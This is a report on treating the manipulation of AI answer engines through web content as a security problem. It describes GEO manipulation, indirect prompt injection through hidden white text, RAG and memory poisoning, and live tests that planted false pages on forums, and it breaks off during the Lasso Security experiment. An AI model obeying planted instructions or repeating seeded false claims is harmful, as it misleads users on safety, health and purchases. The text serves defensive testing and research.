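# Vulnerability disclosure, penetration testing and red teaming applied to the manipulation of AI answers through web content

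## Answer engines, generative engine optimization and three security practices

An answer engine is an AI system that searches the web, or some other collection of documents, and writes a single answer from what it finds. Examples include ChatGPT with search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. A conventional search engine returns a list of links for the reader to compare, whereas an answer engine selects the sources before the reader sees anything and sometimes links to a few of them.

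Companies now pay to influence that selection by publishing pages that answer engines are likely to pick up, a practice marketers call generative engine optimization (GEO). Most GEO is ordinary marketing, but some of it leads an engine to give false information or to recommend a product because its seller planted the recommendation. This requires no break-in, since the pages are public, and the text need not contain any hidden command.

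Security researchers have nonetheless started to treat the manipulation of AI answers as a security problem. They are borrowing vulnerability disclosure, penetration testing and red teaming, which software companies use to find and fix weaknesses. These methods rest on the premise that defenders must map the ways into a system before they can guard them, and they come with habits people formed while working on bugs in code. How well this approach suits a web page that is merely persuasive depends a good deal on how answer engines work.

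### How an answer engine produces an answer

Researchers call the underlying design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component fetches documents relevant to a question, and a large language model writes an answer with their text as part of its input. Companies keep the details private, but their documentation and outside measurements are consistent with this general sequence.

The engine may answer without searching the web. In the developer version of its search tool, OpenAI lets the model either search or answer directly, depending on the request. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, Claude generally searches for news, prices and details of particular companies or products, and answers from its training when the question concerns settled facts or mathematics. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, found a similar split in 80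 real requests to ChatGPT, where 18 of the 23 commercial requests triggered a search, compared with 2 of the 55 informational ones. The sample is small and Tannenbaum works for a GEO company, but the direction is plausible, and it means that web pages matter most when people ask what to buy.

When the engine does search, it rarely uses the user's words. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after seeing the initial results, for a particular compound and the word "conference". Google calls sending several related searches at once "query fan-out". *Explaining GEO*, a marketing trade article (Rijo, 2026), cites an analysis of 5 million such searches from April 2026, in which ChatGPT issued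 2.1 per request and Grok 6.8, and ChatGPT added the word "best" to about 15% of its searches. To appear in the results, a page therefore has to match searches written by the engine.

Each search runs against an index, a stored copy of pages that a crawler has collected. According to the guide for website owners that Google (2026) announced in May, AI Overviews can include a page under the same condition as ordinary search, which is that Google has indexed the page and can show it with a snippet. Google adds that its normal ranking systems choose which pages the AI features draw on. ChatGPT sends some of its rewritten searches to outside search providers, so whether it finds a page can depend on a company other than OpenAI. Many engines then score the retrieved pages again with a reranker, which *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes as ordering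 them by relevance and credibility, and keep only a short list.

A whole page or only a few lines can then enter the model's context, which is the text available to it while it writes. OpenAI's reasoning models can open a page and search within it. The basic version of Anthropic's tool loads every search result into the context, while newer versions have Claude write and run a small program that first filters the results and passes on only the relevant parts. A page can rank well and still contribute nothing because the sentence that mattered to its author was left out at this stage.

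Finally, the model writes its answer, which may cite sources, but the citations are a poor record of the pages it used. OpenAI's developer guide notes that the complete list of pages the model consulted is often longer than the list of links in the answer. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, a 2025 analysis of search-enabled models, found that 30% of responses had no citations, although only 15.6% had involved no visit to a website. Those models are now old. More recently, Tannenbaum ran sixteen requests ten times each through a ChatGPT model with web search. Four of the requests never produced a citation, and well-known brands appeared in answers far more often than links to their sites did.

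So a false sentence in an answer can come from a page the engine cites, from one it used but did not cite, or from something the model absorbed in training. Tannenbaum tried to measure how much live pages matter, using nearly 35,000 observations of GPT and Gemini. When neither a brand nor its website appeared in the visible search trail, the answer named the brand about 3% of the time on GPT and 4% on Gemini. When the engine cited the brand's own site, the answer named the brand 49% and 58% of the time. Fame inflates that gap, because famous brands are more likely both to have their sites cited and to be named anyway. But the gap was still 40 and 49 percentage points when Tannenbaum compared repeated runs of the same request on the same engine, which is harder to explain by fame. The evidence is still observational.

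### Generative engine optimization

The term "generative engine optimization" dates from November 2023. In *GEO*, presented at a data-mining conference the following year, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) tested whether website owners could influence their site's place in an AI-written answer. They built a simple answer engine that took the top five Google results for each question and had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, write an answer with citations. They then picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways. Three of these added statistics, quotations and references to sources, respectively. Another stuffed in keywords from the question, an old way of trying to raise a page's search ranking. The other five changed the style, making the text more authoritative, simpler, more fluent, more technical or richer in unusual words.

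To measure the effect they needed a notion of visibility that makes sense for prose. Their main one, position-adjusted word count, is the share of the answer that rests on a given source, with earlier sentences counting for more:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(c,r)=\frac{\sum_{s\in S_c}|s|\,e^{-\mathrm{pos}(s)/|S|}}{\sum_{s\in S_r}|s|}$$

Here $S_c$ is the set of sentences in the answer $r$ that cite source $c$, $S_r$ is the set of all its sentences, $|s|$ is the number of words in a sentence, $\mathrm{pos}(s)$ is the sentence's place in the answer, and $|S|$ is the number of sentences. The researchers scaled the scores so that the sources in one answer add up to 100%. An unmodified page scored 19.3, close to the 20 that five equal sources would each get. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2, adding statistics to 25.2, and adding references to 24.6. Improving only the fluency raised it to 24.7. Keyword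 stuffing lowered it slightly, to 17.7.

The increase from 19.3 to 27.2 is the 41% gain behind the "up to 40%" that marketers still quote. That gain is relative and amounts to about eight percentage points of the answer. It was also measured on pages that the engine had already retrieved. When the researchers optimized all five pages at once, adding references more than doubled the visibility of the page that Google had ranked fifth and cut that of the top page by 30%, so a good part of the effect is a shift of visibility from some pages to others.

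One of the paper's own examples suggests how the method could be abused. For the question of whether robots should replace humans at work, the model inserts "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" into a sentence that had no figure, and the rewritten page gains 65.5% in visibility. Position-adjusted word count does not depend on whether the 70% is true.

Later tests found less benefit from plain rewriting. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) found such methods "largely ineffective" at moving a source up the order of citations, and found that conventional work on a page's search ranking did more. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH* (unrelated to the similarly named question set from Aggarwal and colleagues), tested fifteen methods under one protocol with 729 target items. The six best rewriting styles moved an item by roughly one place in a list of ten. The choice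 of evaluation script alone changed the measured gains five-fold, which is a reason to be wary of any single percentage in this field, including the original 40%. Google tells website owners in its guide that they don't need to write in a special way for AI systems. Google has an interest in discouraging the practice, but the independent tests tend to support its advice on this point.

None of this makes answer engines hard to influence, but it does make getting a page retrieved more important than polishing it. Most academic work skipped the retrieval stage, which Liu and colleagues tested directly. They invented a concept with no prior presence on the web, wrote about it in ordinary posts on public platforms that answer engines already tended to cite, and monitored ten engines. Eight cited the posts within seven days. Because no other pages covered the concept, the result shows that planted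 posts can get cited, but not that they would beat honest pages on a question many people write about. Liu and colleagues don't claim that they would.

GEO manipulation is the use of GEO to make an answer engine give a false, unsafe or covertly promotional answer. It can use the same techniques as ordinary GEO. In *Position*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a shopper who asks for the best office chair and a retailer that has hired a GEO firm to get its chairs into the answer. Whether this is a service or a deception depends on what the firm publishes and whether anyone discloses it. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that optimization and manipulation differ in intent, not mechanism.

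### One false claim in three forms

Suppose a company sells a space heater, the Norvik 40, that does not switch off when it tips over, but wants people to believe that it does.

The company could write a comparison of twelve heaters, with a table of cut-out times and a quotation from a testing engineer, and post it on a public forum under an ordinary account. A parent asks an answer engine which heater is safest for a nursery. The engine searches, retrieves the post, and repeats that the Norvik 40 cuts out in under a second. This is GEO manipulation, and the post serves as evidence for the answer just as an honest comparison would.

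Or the company could hide a line of white text on a white background, on any page about heaters, that tells AI assistants to recommend the Norvik 40 and mention its tip-over switch. The model then follows the line as an instruction. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into material that the model will later read, instead of typing them into the chat. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) credits the idea to Greshake and colleagues, whose 2023 paper gave the attack its name. The hidden line is useless as evidence and would persuade nobody, so it works only if the model fails to keep instructions apart from data.

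The third route goes through a closed document store. Suppose a retailer's customer-service assistant answers only from the retailer's own product files, and the attacking company gets a forged specification sheet into them. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) lists the usual entry points: an automatic feed that takes in outside documents, a channel open to anyone's contributions, or a break-in to the indexing system. This kind of poisoning can be very efficient because the attacker competes with a limited collection rather than the whole web. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, cites a result in which five crafted documents produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time.

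Poisoning requires a way to write to someone's collection, and injection requires an instruction that survives retrieval and filtering. Liu and colleagues stress that ordinary posts need neither. A retailer can look for poisoning by checking who added a document, and an engine can look for injection by scanning pages for text that addresses the AI, but the heater comparison offers neither kind of trace. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write in *SCI-Defense* that a GEO attack "need not contain an instruction at all". In one of their tests, the added text was a customer's story about choosing a valve hose for a car engine, with unflattering remarks about two rival products. It moved the hose from tenth place to first in a ranking by GPT-4o-mini, though to a shopper it would read like a slightly overwritten review.

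The literature does not agree on what counts as GEO. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) treats prompt injection as the black-hat end of GEO, which would put the white text and the forum post under one heading. Li and colleagues define a GEO attack as a rewrite that keeps the original's facts intact, which would exclude the false claim about the tip-over switch. A definition that includes false claims but excludes injected instructions suits a security assessment better, because false claims do the most harm and prompt injection already has its own remedies.

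### Three practices on one software bug

The bug that security courses usually start with is SQL injection, after the language in which programs query databases. Take an online shop with a page where customers look up an order by its number. The shop's program builds its database command by pasting in whatever the customer typed:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = '1042'`

A visitor who types `1042' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer's orders. The standard fix is a parameterized query, in which the program sends the command and the typed text to the database separately, so the text can never become part of the command.

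In coordinated disclosure, an outsider finds the bug, perhaps a customer whose order reference contains an apostrophe. The finder records the exact input and response, stops once the problem is beyond doubt, and reports it privately to the shop's security contact. The shop reproduces the bug, judges how serious it is, and agrees on a publication date with the finder, commonly allowing ninety days. After the shop repairs the page, one or both publish an account. If the bug is in shop software that thousands of companies install, the notice carries a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue, so that each company can check whether its version is affected. Publishing before the repair would let anyone use the attack, and a promise never to publish would remove much of the pressure to fix the bug. Because the finder acts uninvited and may be breaking the law, many companies offer a safe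 harbour, a promise not to act against people who test in good faith and keep to the rules.

In a penetration test, the shop hires the attacker. The contract covers the order site and its database, excludes the payment provider's systems, and forbids the tester to alter records. Written authorization makes the work legal. The tester explores the site, finds the order form, gets in, and then goes further than a disclosing customer would, because the shop is paying to learn how bad things could get. For example, the tester checks whether the same trick reaches the table of passwords and whether the database account has rights it does not need. The tester then reports the steps, the severity and the recommended repair. After the repair, the tester tries the original input again, along with variants, since a hasty programmer may have blocked only the apostrophe.

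A red team gets a goal rather than a list of systems to test. The shop's management might ask it to obtain the customer file by any agreed means, usually without warning the staff who watch the network. The team may use SQL injection through the form or trick an employee into revealing a password. The exercise tests the shop's people and alarms as much as its code. If one visitor downloads forty thousand records through the order page at three in the morning and nobody notices, that is a finding even though the bug was already known. In AI, the term is now used more loosely for almost any organized attempt, by people or programs, to make a model misbehave, often in a laboratory copy with no defenders on watch.

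### What the practices take for granted

All three depend on four things that code supplies so reliably that security people rarely spell them out.

There must be **an owner** who can receive the report and fix the problem. The shop owns its order page, but the heater comparison is on a forum run by one company, in an index that may belong to another, and is reworded by a third company's model.

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone violate a system's security policy. The shop's policy, written or not, is that customers see only their own orders. The heater company violated no such policy, because it was allowed to post its page and the engine was allowed to read it. Google's spam policy forbids mass-producing pages to manipulate AI responses, but one dishonest comparison is not mass production.

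The string with the apostrophe returns every order each time anyone types it, so the shop's engineers can repeat the finder's demonstration. An answer engine given the same question twice may search the web one time and not the other, or it may word the search differently and get different pages.

SQL injection has an unusually clean fix because the attack works by turning data into a command, and the repair keeps the two apart. Prompt injection is at least the same kind of mistake. The heater comparison, however, was only data, and the engine used it as data, so keeping data and commands apart would not have stopped it. Deleting the post would not stop the next one, and an engine that ignored product comparisons would be little help to a parent buying a heater.

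## Mapping the attack surface of an answer engine

A tester checking whether an answer engine would repeat the false claim about the Norvik 40 would map the system before posting a fake comparison. As in an ordinary security assessment, the first step is to list the points where an outsider can put something into the system that affects what it does. Security engineers call these points the attack surface, and they have developed ways to measure it for software.

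### Measuring an attack surface

In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing wanted to know whether a new release of Windows was more secure than the one before, so they counted features that attackers tend to use, such as open network connections, enabled guest accounts and dynamic web pages. They did not rely on counting the bugs Microsoft had fixed, because that misses undiscovered bugs and gives a trivial bug the same weight as a disastrous one. They compared five versions of Windows on twenty features. Windows Server 2003, as installed, scored much lower than its predecessors. Turning on its web server raised the score only slightly, but doing the same on Windows NT 4.0 raised it sharply. A score means little on its own, because the method only ranks similar systems that face the same threats.

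Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System’s Attack Surface*, replaced the hand-picked list of features with a definition. An attack surface in their model has three parts. The entry and exit points $M$ are the pieces of code through which data comes in or goes out. The channels $C$, such as network sockets, are what an attacker connects through. The untrusted data items $I$ are things like files, which persist and which both the attacker and the system can reach. An item counts for more if an attacker could do more damage with it, and for less if using it takes more effort. The measurement adds up these ratios separately for each part:

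$$\Big\langle \sum_{m\in M}\frac{dp(m)}{ef(m)},\ \sum_{c\in C}\frac{dp(c)}{ef(c)},\ \sum_{d\in I}\frac{dp(d)}{ef(d)}\Big\rangle$$

Here $dp$ is damage potential and $ef$ is effort. Manadhata and Wing estimate damage from technical attributes. Code that runs with administrator rights scores higher than code without them, and a file scores higher than a stored setting because a file can contain a program. They estimate effort from the access rights an attacker must first obtain. A large total means that an attacker can reach whatever bugs there are more easily and do more harm with them, not that the system has many bugs.

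The untrusted data items fit an answer engine best. An attacker who cannot connect to a system can still write to a file that the system will read later, and a forum post can reach an engine that searches the web in much the same way. The weights fit badly because anyone can get the right to post on a forum by signing up, so the real effort is in getting the engine to retrieve the post. The damage also depends mostly on the question. A false cut-out time can start a fire in a nursery, while a false claim about a noodle shop may only lead to a bad lunch, yet both reach the model as plain text.

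Howard and colleagues define a vulnerability as a difference between what a system does and what its designers intended. Their example is a program that should reject any input longer than 512 characters but instead runs code hidden in a longer input. The heater comparison breaks no security policy and produces no such difference, so a false claim can pass through every mapped point of the attack surface without exploiting a bug.

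### The stages and who controls them

Wen and colleagues divide the route from a published page to an answer into three blocks: the people who spread optimized content across the web, the search system that crawls, indexes and ranks it, and the language model that writes the answer. A security assessment needs a finer division because different companies may run the steps within one block.

| Stage | Who can put something in | Who controls it | What an attacker does there |
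|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Anyone with an account or a domain | The site that hosts the page | Posts planted pages, fake reviews or hidden instructions |
| Indexing | The crawler, from public pages | The search company | Makes sure the crawler finds the page |
| Query expansion | The user and the model | The answer engine's company | Writes pages to match the likely searches |
| Ranking | Nobody directly, but outsiders supply the signals | The search company, then the engine's reranker | Borrows the standing of a well-regarded site |
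| Reading | The author of every retrieved page | The answer engine's company | Supplies false evidence, or an indirect prompt injection |
| Writing and citing | The model | The answer engine's company | Gains a mention or a citation |
| Stored memory | The user, and anyone whose words the assistant mistakes for the user's | The assistant's company and, in part, the user | Plants a lasting preference |

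Even Google, which runs both an index and an answer engine, does not control the first row. In their work on fake products in AI recommendations, Luo and Chen assume an attacker with no access to the model, its training data, the index or the user's prompt. This attacker can only publish pages that rank well.

Some kinds of site are easier to publish on than others. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) sorts 2,250 search results for Chinese-language shopping questions into three classes according to who may publish there. Editorial pages, such as licensed media and brands' own sites, require an institution's approval. Commercial pages, such as marketplace listings, admit only sellers, who must fill in a fixed form. User-generated pages, such as forums and blog platforms, let any account holder post free text. User-generated pages made up 23% of all results but 52% of first-place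 results, and 74% of the questions had at least one in the top three. Luo and Chen counted sites they could not classify as commercial, so the true shares of user-generated pages are probably higher.

A false page also does the most harm in first place. When Luo and Chen falsified a single page in that position, the two most susceptible models recommended the fake product 27% of the time. The same page worked in only 1–4% of cases when it was lower in the list. So, at least for shopping questions in Chinese, the most influential position is often the one that strangers can most easily write to. Other engines and languages may rely on forums less.

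At the query-expansion stage the attacker has to guess what the engine will search for. Wen and colleagues treat a planted text as a combination of two parts. The retrieval booster, $b$, makes the page match likely searches, and the ranking shifter, $c$, changes what the model writes once the page is in its context. For a topic $t$, the attacker picks the booster that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\Pi(t)}\big[\mathrm{Sim}(q,b)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(b)\le L$$

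where $q$ is a question that users might ask about the topic, $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how closely the text matches it, and $\ell(b)\le L$ limits the length. The attacker then picks the shifter that maximizes $\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\Pi(t)}[U(q,t;C(q))]$, where $C(q)$ is the set of pages that reach the model and $U$ is the change in how prominently the answer features the topic. In the heater comparison, a heading such as "Which space heater is safest for a nursery?" would be a booster, and the line about cutting out in under a second would be a shifter.

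Commercial GEO firms have to work on both. Wen and colleagues reviewed the websites and blogs of Profound, AirOps and two other firms. Judging by that material, the firms use a language model to write many versions of the questions customers might ask, put these to live engines repeatedly, and note which sites the engines cite. They then place matching text on those sites, including Reddit. In doing so, they already map the attack surface from the outside for their clients.

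That map is unstable, because a small change in a question's wording can change the sources. Wen and colleagues put 30 questions to seven OpenAI and Gemini models, then repeated the questions with about 13% of the words altered. The Gemini models cited a different set of sites for all 30 pairs. GPT-5.4 did so for 83% of them, and the older GPT-4o for 13%. With Gemini 3 Flash, on average 87% of the sites cited across a pair of answers appeared in only one of the two. Wen and colleagues do not report how much the citations change when someone asks an identical question twice, so part of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. Either way, a tester who knows the pages behind one answer can infer little about the pages behind the answer to a near-identical question.

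A retrieved page may also influence the next search, as in OpenAI's cancer drug example. A planted page that praises an invented brand could lead the engine to search for that brand, and it would find only the attacker's pages.

Ranking then keeps only a short list of results, so a slightly closer match can carry a page over the cut-off. Wen and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, a minor change to a ranking formula can redirect a great many users at once, even though the products have not changed. An answer engine that gets its results from an outside provider may not learn that the formula has changed.

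### What the standard catalogues name

Security teams seldom draw such a map from scratch. They can start from a catalogue of known techniques, and a prominent one for AI systems is *ATLAS* (2020), which the American non-profit MITRE keeps up to date. Its July 2026 release covers many of the techniques in the table. "Gather RAG-Indexed Targets" means finding out which sources a system draws on, which is roughly what the GEO firms do. "LLM Prompt Obfuscation" includes white text on a white background. At the writing stage, "Citations" includes getting a system to give a correct citation to material the attacker supplied, and "Publish Hallucinated Entities" describes an attacker registering a web address or company name that a model has made up. "AI Agent Context Poisoning" covers stored memory.

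The Norvik 40 comparison is harder to place. The nearest entry is "Retrieval Content Crafting", which describes content written to be retrieved by users' queries and to influence those users. MITRE notes that such content can stand alone, without any prompt injection, and that part of the entry could define GEO manipulation. But the entry also requires the attacker to get the content into the victim's database, by breaking in or by abusing the way the system takes in documents. A heater company that posts on a forum does neither, and the index that picks up its post takes in pages from everyone. "RAG Poisoning" explicitly covers false or misleading information, but it also has the attacker placing documents where a particular system will index them, which fits a retailer's product files better than the open web.

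A third entry, "AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning", comes closer in one respect, because MITRE revised it on July 31, 2026, and it now covers search indexes and outside data services, with false information as one possible payload. But MITRE assigns content on attacker-controlled websites to a different entry, "Drive-by Compromise", which is about sites that carry a prompt injection or malicious code. The heater company's false claim therefore fits "AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning" reasonably well if it appears on a forum, but fits neither entry well if the company publishes it on its own site. MITRE grades "AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning" as "feasible", which is below the "demonstrated" and "realized" grades it gives to other techniques.

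OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, also publishes a top ten for AI agents. Its sixth item is memory poisoning, which an independent summary titled *MITRE ATLAS* pairs with MITRE's entry for stored memory. These catalogues are useful for testing hidden instructions, private document stores and memory, but a team that built its test plan only from them could easily leave out a public page that is merely persuasive.

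### Manipulation in actual use

The best-documented campaign so far targeted assistants' stored memory. In February 2026 Microsoft described a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning, in which companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or, in one case, to remember a financial blog as the place to go for cryptocurrency. Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, all real businesses, in 14 industries including health and finance. Much of this appears to come from ready-made tools such as CiteMET, a free package that marketers promote as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

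These figures count attempts. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior reported earlier. Because the link contains an instruction, the technique is prompt injection and not GEO manipulation as this report uses the term. It bypasses indexing and ranking, since clicking the link on the website sends the instruction straight to the assistant. It can, however, make later GEO manipulation easier. Microsoft notes that many of these sites also host comments and forums, and an assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust what strangers post there.

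The other well-known case involved ordinary-looking text. On March 15, 2026, China Central Television exposed commercial GEO operators in its annual consumer rights broadcast. According to Luo and Chen, who cite the *South China Morning Post*, these operators could post fake reviews online and have a fake brand among the top recommendations of mainstream Chinese AI assistants within hours. Wen and colleagues cite an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents about what appears to be the same affair, in which assistants allegedly recommended fictitious or low-quality products. The broadcast is good evidence that people were selling this service and that it could work quickly, but it doesn't show how many answers the operators changed.

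Microsoft could find its 50 prompts because each one contained an instruction. The search it published for other security teams looks for links to AI assistants whose prompts include words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". It would miss a dishonest heater comparison, which contains no instruction. The public record will therefore tend to overstate the share of manipulation that uses instructions, and the small number of documented cases without them is poor evidence of how common such cases are.

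### Thinly covered topics

Engines can also repeat falsehoods without anyone trying to manipulate them. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. NewsGuard suggested, though, that the network was flooding the web to influence AI systems, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

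*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, ran a small test of that explanation. On April 22, 2025 the researchers submitted 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and from Bern, using four instances of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 responses (8%), and only four of those used the link to support a falsehood. Part of the gap with NewsGuard's 33% comes from how NewsGuard counted, since the researchers say it grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

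The researchers attribute most of the citations to "data voids", topics that reputable sources barely cover, so a search returns whatever exists. Three of their prompts concerned claims that major media had widely debunked. Five came from NewsGuard and were very specific, and five more matched obscure Pravda stories, such as one about biological laboratories in Armenia. The 34 citations came almost entirely from the specific prompts. The researchers argue that if the grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

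That argument is weaker than it looks, because an operator with a limited budget would do best where nobody else has written. One would therefore expect citations to be concentrated in obscure topics with or without competent manipulation. The lack of other sources explains why a Pravda page came up, but someone still had to publish that page, and the researchers concede that people can create data voids deliberately. The percentages also deserve little weight, since they come from 13 prompts and models that are now old. The finding more likely to hold up is that planted material had almost no success on subjects that the press had covered well.

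At the writing and citing stage, the study also found that of the 30 responses that cited a Pravda site without endorsing its claim, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented it as one side of a set of conflicting reports. An answer can thus give a planted page some credibility even without endorsing its claim.

Thin coverage is normal for consumer products. Few people have written anything about the tip-over switch on a minor brand of heater, for example. The concept that Liu and colleagues got eight engines to cite was a data void because they had invented it. Luo and Chen saw a related pattern when they rewrote the top three search results to name a fake brand and showed them to twelve models. On average across the models, the fake brand appeared in 82% of answers about dining but only 23% of answers about phones and computers. They attribute this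 difference to how much information the models already have about the real brands in each category. Because they put the false pages at the top themselves, the figures measure how readily the models repeat such a page's claims, not how easily the page would reach the top. Reaching the top is probably harder for pages about phones too, since many established sites compete to review them.

### What a tester can still list

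Manadhata and Wing define an attack surface relative to a given environment, and they compare two systems only within the same one. For an answer engine, the environment is the open web. Any map of its attack surface will be incomplete, because a full list of untrusted data items would have to cover every page that a search might return, including pages not yet written. Microsoft could shrink the attack surface of Windows by shipping a server with some features switched off, but OpenAI cannot stop strangers from publishing, and it has limited say over how an outside search provider ranks what they publish.

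Software testers face a milder form of this problem in large applications. OWASP's *Attack Surface Analysis Cheat Sheet* recommends sorting entry points into types and counting how many there are of each, so that a tester can budget the work and notice when the risk has changed without understanding each one. The same approach can be applied to an answer engine, with the seven stages as the list of entry points. Sources can be sorted by who is able to write to them, as Luo and Chen did, and topics by how much reliable material exists and how much harm a wrong answer would do. A question about nursery heaters from minor brands involves user-generated sources, little reliable material and serious potential harm, so it deserves a tester's time well before a question about the best-selling phone.

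Such a list goes out of date, but keeping it current is cheap. Wen and colleagues suggest sampling questions from each topic, running the same questions on several engines daily for two weeks and weekly after that, and logging the answers and citations. They estimate that ten thousand queries through the public developer interfaces cost between $50 and $325, depending on the engine and on whether a model also writes an answer. If the answers about nursery heaters switch from citing consumer-testing magazines to citing a forum, the forum is now worth trying with a planted page.

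## Penetration testing with planted web pages

To test an answer engine from the outside, a penetration tester publishes a web page, waits for the engine to find it, and asks the engine a question that a customer might ask. This is less direct than testing an order form, where the tester enters something and sees the response. Other companies run most of the systems involved between publishing the page and getting the answer, and anyone on the web can open the planted page during the test.

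Reported results range from a 98% success rate to no effect from forty posts. Much of this variation arises because some tests covered more of the steps between web page and AI answer than others.

### A test from start to finish

Liu and colleagues have published the most complete account of a live test. In April 2026 they posted 27 articles on nine public sites, queried ten engines daily for 15 days, and deleted the articles during the test.

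A tester interested in the Norvik 40 should not post the actual false claim about it, because a parent might read it and buy the heater. It is safer to post a claim of the same kind that nobody can act on, such as one about a safety feature on a fictional heater. Liu and colleagues excluded the topics of health, finance, politics and public safety, impersonated no real people, and named only plainly fictional institutions.

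Inventing the subject also makes it easier to tell where an answer came from. If nobody has ever written about a thing, an engine that describes it in the planted articles' terms has almost certainly drawn on them. For subjects that people already discuss, Liu and colleagues gave each article a marker, meaning a distinctive phrase or figure that they could later look for in answers. Before publishing, they put questions about each invented subject to all ten engines and computed what they call its prior knowledge density:

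$$\mathrm{PKD}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i(t)$$

Here $N$ is the number of engines, and $S_i(t)$ is 1 if engine $i$ makes at least one specific claim about topic $t$ and 0 otherwise. They required a score below 0.05. With ten engines the lowest score above zero is 0.1, so a specific claim from a single engine would have disqualified the topic. For established topics they ran the same check on the markers.

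The tester then needs somewhere to publish. Liu and colleagues tried to register three accounts on each of 22 sites that engines cite. On 15, the obstacles to both registering and posting were low or moderate, and 18 either reviewed posts within minutes or had no visible review. Some heavily cited sites were harder to use. Toutiao, a Chinese news platform, required 1,000 followers, and Reddit required karma, the points users earn from other people's votes.

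The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. For each of five little-known places, Liu and colleagues wrote a matching pair of articles and put one on a site that the engines often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The often-cited site produced the first citation or marker every time. The researchers then added more articles to the rarely cited sites. The best of those sites needed 20 articles before a citation or marker appeared, and a self-hosted blog with 40 articles still had no citations within a week. The pairs differed in topic and timing, so these numbers don't show how many articles on a rarely cited site would generally match one on an often-cited site.

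Testers can rewrite the planted page using ordinary GEO techniques or change its format, for instance by turning it into a ranked list. A more elaborate technique is to publish additional pages that repeat the claim, so that it seems to have independent support.

Engines differ widely in how soon they cite a planted page. Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, cited the invented concept on the first day, while ChatGPT and Baidu's Wenxin took three to five days. A tester who stopped after two days would have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT was not susceptible. Alibaba's Qwen never cited the invented concept during the 15 days, but it cited the articles on the other two subjects on the first day. An engine that ignores one planted page may therefore still cite another.

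Liu and colleagues asked their questions during the same period each day, with memory and history features switched off where the engine allowed it. The questions moved from general to practical. For a product, the researchers asked first whether it suited a particular situation, then how it compared with rivals, and finally whether to buy it.

A tester of a closed engine sees only the answer and its links. Liu and colleagues therefore recorded separately whether an answer linked to a planted article and whether it contained a marker. In the first seven days, 176 of 1,004 answers (17.5%) had such a link and 75 (7.5%) had a marker. An answer with a link but no marker shows that the engine found the page but left out its distinctive claims. If the engine retrieved a page but neither cited nor repeated it, the tester cannot tell that the page was retrieved.

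Testers who work with open-source systems can watch retrieval directly. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, did this with research agents, which run many searches and write a long report from the results. No report mentioned the invented product or company unless the planted text had reached the agent, so they could split the attack's success into two factors:

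$$\Pr[M]=\Pr[E]\cdot\Pr[M\mid E]$$

$E$ is the event that the planted text reaches the agent, and $M$ is the event that the report mentions the invented name. The retrieval rate is $P(E)$ and the acceptance rate is $P(M \mid E)$. Their product is the attack success rate over all runs. If a tester gives the page directly to the model instead of letting a search find it, the retrieval rate is 1.

The last step is to remove the page, which is harder than deleting a file from a test server because AI engines can keep citing a page after it is deleted. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after the eleventh day's questions. Doubao was still citing the invented concept on day 15, when the daily questions ended, and several other engines kept citing deleted articles at a low level, probably from stored copies. The team logged the address and final status of every post, added a research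 notice to those it could still edit, and watched for people resharing the material. It later rechecked all ten engines to see whether the inventions still appeared.

### The Lasso Security experiment

The 98% figure comes from Lasso Security, an AI security company. In June 2026 it described an experiment that used a plausible-looking website of gluten-free recipes. One article falsely claimed that colloidal silver, a liquid containing fine silver particles, heals celiac disease. Colloidal silver has no scientific backing as a treatment and can be harmful. The site had no hidden text and no instructions addressed to an AI.

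*GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Lasso carried out 5,525 runs on five models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-4-Maverick, DeepSeek-R1, Grok and Claude Haiku 4.5. Another AI model then judged how strongly each answer presented colloidal silver as a scientifically supported treatment. Lasso's researcher Eliya Saban explains in the CloudTweaks interview *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026) that the success rates count only runs that this judge scored as real promotion of the claim. An answer that cited the recipe site but rejected its claims about silver would not count.

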